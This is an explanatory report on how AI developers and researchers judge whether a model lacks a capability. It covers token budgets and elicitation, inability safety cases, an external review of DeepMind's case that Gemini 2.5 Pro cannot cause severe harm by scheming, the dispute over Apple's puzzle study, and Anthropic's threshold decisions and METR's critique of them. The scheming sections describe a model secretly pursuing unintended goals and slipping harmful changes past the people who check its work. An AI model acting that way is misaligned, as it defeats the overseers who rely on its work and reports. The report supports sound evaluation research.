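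McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores depend on the inference budget. The team, mostly from AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens (words or parts of words) than tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain when the budget was raised from the usual level, or the top of the usual range, to the larger one.

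| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

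The FrontierMath result is not very precise because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain was between one and two extra problems per model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each submission was correct, and 8.3 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues counted even a run without feedback as a success if any of its answers was right, so a user who couldn't recognise the right answer would benefit less.

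The token budget can matter most on long tasks. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Even a thousand failed runs with a limit of 10 million tokens would not have shown that the models couldn't do it. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* similarly reports that models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks.

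### Rising curves and plateaus

Testers can plot a model's score against its budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only the highest one they paid for. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

**gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2**

If the last doubling of the budget raised a score from 40% to 41.5%, the slope is 1.5 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 5 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. McFadyen and colleagues describe a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth. By that standard, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

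AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau in the range tested. Performance might level off just beyond that range, but a tester who has only seen it rise has no evidence of a ceiling. On such a curve, if one gain takes a doubling of the budget, the next gain of the same size takes another doubling. A failed test could therefore still show that the model cannot do a task on a small computing budget, even though it would not show that the model cannot do the task at all.

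A plateau in a model's score is better evidence of inability, because it shows that more of the same resource, used in the same way, made little difference over the range tested. In the joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of hacking tasks. A much larger token budget hardly raised its score, which suggests that the limit was not the main reason it failed.

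However, using the same budget differently may still help. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, longer runs on HealthBench added almost nothing. But when they divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best, the share of tasks on which a model reached a set score rose from 50% to 78%. The rules of a test can also create a plateau. The experiment's software stopped a run when the model gave three similar answers in a row, which happened in most unsolved runs on several benchmarks. A better scaffold might have led the model to try something new.

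Scores can also rise again after a plateau. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its score rose only 1.9 points from low to medium, but 21.7 points from medium to high. A tester who stopped at medium would have seen a convincing plateau. GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points across the same settings, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to another.

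A flat curve of score against token budget is least informative when a test has only one long task and scores it pass or fail. The score stays at zero until the budget is large enough for the whole task, however close the model has come. Testers learn more if they also count partial progress. The Last Ones has 32 steps, so they can distinguish a model that gets stuck at step 3 from one that reaches step 30 before its tokens run out.

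### Can testing set an upper limit?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that current methods can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, however thorough the tests. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything it can do. The paper's main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold built by another team, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. The paper adds that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material it reads while working.

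*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI companies. A company's test measures what the model can do with that company's prompts, scaffold and training budget, and outsiders with better ones may get the model to do more.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to set a more limited bound. Sometimes a developer needs to know only what certain people could get a model to do, rather than everything it could do. A red team can stand in for those people. If the team is at least as capable as they are and still fails, they will probably fail too. For example, if the concern is terrorists who act alone, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely attackers combined, and its members are probably more skilled.

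The comparison has to include help that attackers could get from others. A red team of 100 can't match everyone who experiments with AI models, one of whom may publish a much better scaffold. But the red team can read the same publications. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. Once people can download the model, the developer can't take it back, so the first round of tests would have to allow for methods nobody has invented yet.

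Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. They say that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests and permission to fine-tune them. But these disappear if someone steals the model, and a hostile government might match the testers' money and expertise. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important dangers or drew out too little of what models could do. They also point out that an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had discovered, a risk that comparing testers with human attackers doesn't address.

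The two sides largely agree about what a bound on misuse requires, but disagree about how often anyone can meet the requirement. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, one set of testers fell far short, which is a good reason to distrust a low score from a simple set-up. Concluding that all testers must fall short would repeat the mistake that Papert saw in Dreyfus. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove that elicitation is complete, but a decision usually requires only a good estimate of how much the testers are likely to have missed.

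Testers can use positive controls to estimate how likely they are to detect a capability that is present. Suppose a team finds the hidden skill in 18 out of 20 password-locked models. If its detection probability is also about 90% for the capability in question, then a failure to find that capability lowers a 50% belief that it is present to about 9%. But an artificially hidden skill may be easier to find than one that needs an unusual scaffold. Recording how often other teams later beat the original scores would also help. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important results.

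### From a failed test to "it cannot cause this harm"

Testers can't let a model try to help someone shut down a power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe or cheap tasks that stand in for the capability that matters. The results can support an inability argument, a structured case that a system is safe because it can't cause a given harm. In its simplest form, the argument is that the harm requires skill S, the model fails tests of S, and so the model can't cause the harm.

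*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a fuller version. A red team works out how users or the AI system itself could cause the harm, then designs proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do to succeed. The developer shows that the model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out this type of ability. Finally, the developer argues that the model will stay incapable while in use, even if it learns or people modify it.

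*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about hacking. It starts with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. One of these is enabling someone without technical expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The proxy tasks, which stand in for a real attack, are hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. The developer must then give evidence that the exercises are a good indicator of real hacking ability and that the tests followed good practice. Goemans and colleagues also list what could defeat each claim, so that reviewers can see where the argument might fail. They don't think anyone can list entirely new types of attack in advance, so they rely on monitoring after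 release for those.

A failed proxy task helps rule out a harm only if the harm requires the skill the task tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Declare and Justify* that this inference fails if there is another route to the harm that nobody anticipated. A burglar who fails a lock-picking test may still get into the house by breaking a window. The proxy must also be no harder than the real task. A burglar who can't pick the lock on a bank vault may still be able to pick the lock on a front door.

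Doubts about each step of the argument add up. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the harm requires the skill, 90% sure that the proxy tasks measure it, and 90% sure that the testers brought out the model's best performance. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. If one of them is wrong, the model may still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show it.

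*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and need other arguments as models became more capable. Inability arguments have therefore mostly been used on models that seemed clearly too weak to be dangerous, where a faulty argument can still reach the right conclusion.

### A review of Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument concluding that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of the model's own circumstances. It then used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two, which is enough to rule out such harm if both are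 necessary.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly, but couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard they would apply to a release decision and found serious faults.

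The main claim was about severe harm in general, but the argument seemed to cover only harm from an AI system with the wrong goals. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the claim included accidents and misuse by people. The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show expert stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

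The premise that severe harm requires expert stealth also has counterexamples. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill. But in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Each disaster followed from one bad change to a system with privileged access, and neither required expert stealth.

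Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also object that both cases were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change past the people who check its work. That might take some concealment, but CrowdStrike's checks missed a fault that no one was trying to hide, so a saboteur seems unlikely to need the stealth of the most skilled humans. Failing a test of expert stealth is therefore not enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, though the example doesn't show that it was dangerous.

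DeepMind also did not say how long its conclusion would hold. It set a warning level for each critical level of capability. If a model stayed below the warning level, DeepMind assumed that any models developed before the next regular test would stay below the critical level. Yet situational awareness and some of the skills needed for stealth also make an AI product more useful, so developers have reasons to improve them. Barrett and colleagues recommended specifying what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

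## What did the dispute over Apple's reasoning study show?

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely at some classic puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Newspapers treated the result as news about the future of AI. A critic pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and other teams repeated and extended the experiments. The claims in the dispute range from "these models failed these puzzles" to "this kind of AI can't really reason", and some have held up much better than others.

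### The four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules, and because they suspected that models had already seen answers to the standard mathematics tests. They used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
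- **Checker Jumping.** A row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, with one empty space between them, must swap places. Checkers move only forwards, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

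To move a tower of *n* disks, the player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, 15 take 32,767 and 20 take 1,048,575. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a bigger tower mainly tests whether someone can keep following it.

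Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. For comparison, they ran Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. They collected 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

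On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but most models failed at nine disks. Models failed Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves. Claude failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips, and could make a mistake as early as the fourth. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a model that gets none of 25 answers right could still have a success rate of up to 11%.

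The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but became shorter near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including a full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

### From the paper to the headlines

Shojaee and colleagues made claims of different strengths. They reported that accuracy collapsed in the models they tested, which describes their data. In their conclusion, they went further and wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that the puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but readers would get little sense of that limit from the title, which calls thinking an illusion.

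Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, cite two of the headlines that followed Apple's study. The Guardian ran a comment piece by Gary Marcus under "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can learn the rule for the Tower of Hanoi, but few adults would write out 255 moves without a mistake. The Wall Street Journal's headline, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", is a forecast, and the experiment didn't measure how fast models were improving.

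### Lawsen's objections

The same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design caused the collapse. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The first objection was about output limits. Writing a move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000. With 15 disks, the list of moves alone would be about five times the limit, so a model was certain to fail however well it reasoned.

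Lawsen also objected that the scoring didn't distinguish a model that stopped writing on purpose from one that didn't know how to continue. In one transcript that a Twitter user posted, a model described the pattern and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* number of moves, which is much harder than finding any solution, although the simulator accepted any solution. The prompt printed in a revised version of Apple's paper no longer includes the word "minimum".

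The most damaging objection concerned River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for every crossing with more than three pairs, but the puzzle has no solution with that boat for six or more pairs. With four or more seats, any number of pairs can cross. A model that correctly answered "this can't be done" in the impossible cases would have scored zero, though Lawsen gave no transcript of a model doing so.

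### Failures on short puzzles

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and crossings of six or more pairs. They described the large crossings as "less suitable" for testing planning, though these have no solution. They kept their main conclusion because the models had also failed on short, solvable puzzles.

There was a good case that the token limit did not explain some of the models' failures in Apple's study. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. The models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 or 50 of 255, whereas a model that had stopped early to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list. Solutions to the three-pair river crossing and the 24-move checkers puzzle are shorter still.

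Lawsen first assumed that models write out the whole list so far after every move and so would reach the token limit at about seven disks. After commenters explained that models don't do this, Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit and proposed that models misjudge how many tokens they have. That may explain some of the answers that stopped early, but not the illegal moves.

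Some of Apple's other replies were weaker. To test whether random word choice caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token, and it still failed. But at that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so many runs amount to about one try. In Blocks World with four blocks, DeepSeek-R1 failed at temperature zero but succeeded 44% of the time with normal sampling. The temperature-zero result alone would have wrongly suggested that the model lacked the ability to solve the puzzle, when it could solve it unreliably.

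Apple's researchers also reported that supplying a method didn't help with Checker Jumping. However, that method was trial and error, in which the model tries each possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck. The model still has to search for the solution. Their Tower of Hanoi prompt gave a procedure that leads directly to the solution, so that result is much better evidence of trouble with following instructions.

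### Does writing a program count as reasoning?

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise accuracy figure. Lawsen concluded that the models understood the solution and that Apple had tested their ability to write out a long answer.

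Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about understanding. They compared a model that uses tools to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam because software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

Each side is right about a different claim. Reproducing a famous program doesn't show that a model could have solved an unfamiliar puzzle. But Apple's own experiment gave models the steps for solving the puzzle, so their failures there were failures to carry out those steps. Someone can understand long division and still make mistakes when dividing a thousand-digit number. Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't follow steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. The Lua programs in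 Lawsen's test were simple, but they show that a model can write a correct program without being able to carry out its steps reliably. And if the question is whether people can get a correct solution from these systems, a working program shows that they can.

### How small errors produce a collapse

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its probability of making *L* correct moves in a row is *p* to the power *L*. Each extra disk doubles *L*, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden breakdown.

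| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a ten-disk tower. The researchers labelled the disks in random order, so that a model couldn't reproduce a memorised solution, and asked for progressively more moves, starting with the first few. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's study, and the curve fitted their formula for accumulating random errors, which they took as evidence against a failure of reasoning. A good fit can't prove what caused the errors, but it means that a sharp drop in accuracy isn't evidence of a special barrier at eight disks.

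### The replication

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. This is evidence against output limits as the main explanation, though ten failures in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

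In another test, two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle. They did worse than one copy alone and began to struggle at four disks, mostly moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. Someone who had seen only this test would have badly underestimated what the model could do alone.

The river-crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, where the models in Apple's study had failed at three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and three seats, a case with very few solutions.

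The 100-pair result shows that a model can write a long, correct list of moves, but not that it can plan a difficult crossing. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so everyone is always with their own agent. This takes 197 trips, but they all follow the same pattern.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the Tower of Hanoi must be hard because of its structure, since shorter answers hadn't helped. Another team soon gave a reason to doubt this conclusion.

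### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

A separate call to the model produced each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position, which an outside program passed to the next call. No call had to process a long history, in which earlier text can cause confusion.

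For each move, the program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the program requires a lead of *k* votes, then even if all the wrong answers agree with one another:

**chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)**

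If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a model has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without voting. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect solution is about 35%, and with a three-vote lead it is about 99.9%. Voting works this well only because each vote is about one move. Two complete million-move solutions would almost never match, so no solution would be likely to gain the required lead.

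Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, which suggests that individual moves don't get harder in a bigger tower. With one error per 1,000 moves, a model would solve an eight-disk tower about three times in four without voting. So voting can't fully explain why gpt-4.1-mini got past the point where Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and asked for only one move at a time, and comparing the two studies can't separate those effects.

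The experiment refutes the claim that systems built from models like gpt-4.1-mini can't carry out very long sequences of steps. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that models fail when they must write everything in one answer. It also doesn't show whether gpt-4.1-mini could have found the solution, because people chose the strategy and divided up the work.

### When voting fails

The voting formula needs each answer to be right more than half the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a follow-up by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found a puzzle where this condition fails. The researchers supplied a reliable strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call. Most moves caused no trouble, but at a few positions a model gave the same wrong answer more often than the right one, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

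With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. A general limit on reasoning should not disappear when the puzzle gets larger. The most common mistake was miscopying the new position. o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long run of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, but they didn't try it.

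Pushkin and Abbé did find another remedy. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forwards. They therefore had models predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions whenever the single-move answers disagreed, and combined the predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved all the 15-checker puzzles, and o4-mini went from 0% to 76% with 13 checkers, using about seven million tokens per solution. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so even the single-move failures may partly reflect under-elicitation.

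Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They still found abrupt drops in accuracy beyond a certain puzzle size, often of more than 50%. They had proposed that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, whereas one that matches patterns should collapse. But for several of their puzzles they also give the formula *p* to the power *L*, which produces a steep fall for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a careful person. The steepness of the drop therefore doesn't show which kind of model was tested.

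### Which claims survived?

The narrowest findings in Apple's study have held up best. The finding that models wrote less on the hardest puzzles is harder to assess, because it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had got them to write more. The table covers claims from both sides, including some that readers inferred from the paper but that do not appear in it.

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
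|---|---|---|
| The tested models fail towers of about nine disks in one answer | Survived | The errors came long before the output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a similar size |
| Supplying the recipe doesn't prevent the collapse in one answer | Survived for the Tower of Hanoi | For Checker Jumping, the "recipe" was a search by trial and error |
| Failures on towers of 13 or more disks show poor reasoning | Fell | The solution didn't fit within 64,000 tokens |
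| Failures on crossings with six or more pairs show poor reasoning | Fell | With three seats, these puzzles have no solution |
| Reasoning models can't manage even small river crossings | Fell as a general claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats |
| Output limits explain the whole collapse | Fell | Models made illegal moves early in short puzzles |
| Systems built from language models can't carry out very long procedures | Fell | One made 1,048,575 correct moves, with the strategy supplied |
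| Longer reasoning wouldn't help beyond the point of collapse | Not tested in these studies | Models chose how much to write, and nobody made them continue |
| Current approaches face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning | Not tested in these studies | A few puzzles can't represent reasoning in general |

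## How do AI developers decide that a dangerous capability is absent?

Researchers could leave the dispute over Apple's puzzles unresolved, but a company with a finished AI model has to decide how to release it. Several developers have published policies that tie this decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A company that concludes its model is below a threshold saves the cost of those safeguards, and everyone else goes without their protection. Anthropic has documented its decisions in unusual detail, and outsiders have published criticism of several of them.

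### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2, the baseline, included training models to refuse dangerous requests. Level 3 added real-time filters on conversations and over 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. A model needed Level 3 if it could significantly help people who have basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

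Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that a model also needed Level 3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. Anthropic had met that burden for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not meet it for Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. In one trial, people did about two and a half times as well on relevant tasks with its help. These results did not show that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic was still investigating that when it released the model, and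 said it might return the model to Level 2 if it found that it could not. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had improved less, so Anthropic kept it at Level 2.

The decision to use the filters fits the C/(C+L) rule, which weighs the harm of a needless precaution against the harm of wrongly dismissing a danger. The filters blocked some legitimate questions and used some extra computing power, but leaving them out could have contributed to mass deaths if Opus 4 had the capability. Because that harm would be so much greater, even a small probability that the model had the capability justified the filters.

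OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its next generation of models to reach the high-risk level of its own policy, according to the online research report *Bioweapons*. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf, and treated it as having reached that level in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind took on a harder task when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming.

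Anthropic used bioweapon filters as a precaution because it couldn't rule out a danger, but it did not apply them to all traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the company's August 2026 disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, without Anthropic noticing, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

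### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI research. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company worried that such models could speed up AI progress so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, and published its evidence in the *System Card* (2026), a 200-page account of the model's tests.

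Specialist teams test a model and write a report, a separate team criticises the report, and the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. The testers try several versions saved during training, including some not trained to refuse requests, and use the highest score. This is sensible for a negative claim because it reduces the chance of underestimating what the model can do.

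Most of the automated tests could no longer help rule the capability out, because Opus 4.6 did too well on them. Anthropic had designed one set of research tasks so that a score below 0.6 would rule it out, while a higher score would only call for a closer look. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. In another test, models had to speed up a piece of software. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, so the standard scaffold had produced less than half the speedup the model was capable of.

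Opus 4.6 could pass such tests without being able to do a researcher's whole job, which includes projects that last for weeks. But because it had passed them, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of work on scaffolding and tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

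Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as none out of 16.

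Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Staff said that the model had trouble revising its plans and lost track of large codebases, although half of them thought it had at least doubled their productivity. Anthropic's records of everyday use also contained many tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. For a threshold of *full* automation, these failures are probably better evidence than the survey. A model that regularly fails routine parts of a job can't yet do the whole job, unless better tools would fix those failures.

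Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a grey zone. It also limited how much depended on the verdict. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed Level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote and published a report on that risk anyway.

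### METR's review of the survey

Later that month, Anthropic used the survey in its first Risk Report to support a broader conclusion, that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

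METR's main objection was to the choice of answers. The lowest probability that staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Sixteen such answers can show only that the staff thought replacement less likely than not. If wrongly dismissing the capability would be 99 times as bad as a needless precaution, dismissing it is justified only when its probability is below 1%, and no pattern of answers to this question could have shown that.

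The follow-up was a smaller problem. Anthropic had good reason to query answers that contradicted one another, but it contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Nobody would have found out if any of the eleven others had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

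One of the five never directly answered the question a second time. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

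The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. The title mentioned the safety level at stake, the first line said the results would help rule that level in or out, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "below 1%" or a space to write in any percentage.

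Sixteen people would be a small sample even without these problems. If all 16 had freely given the same answer and were a random sample of the technical staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed. The sample was not random, because Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, reasoning that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But heavy users also know best what the model can do with good prompts and tools, so a survey meant to support a negative claim should report their answers separately.

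METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the estimates by Anthropic's staff were imprecise, but not that they underrated Opus 4.6, because the programmers' mistake was to overrate the tools.

Two further objections concerned the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, for instance, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. The second objection was that progress could become dangerously fast even without full automation, if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

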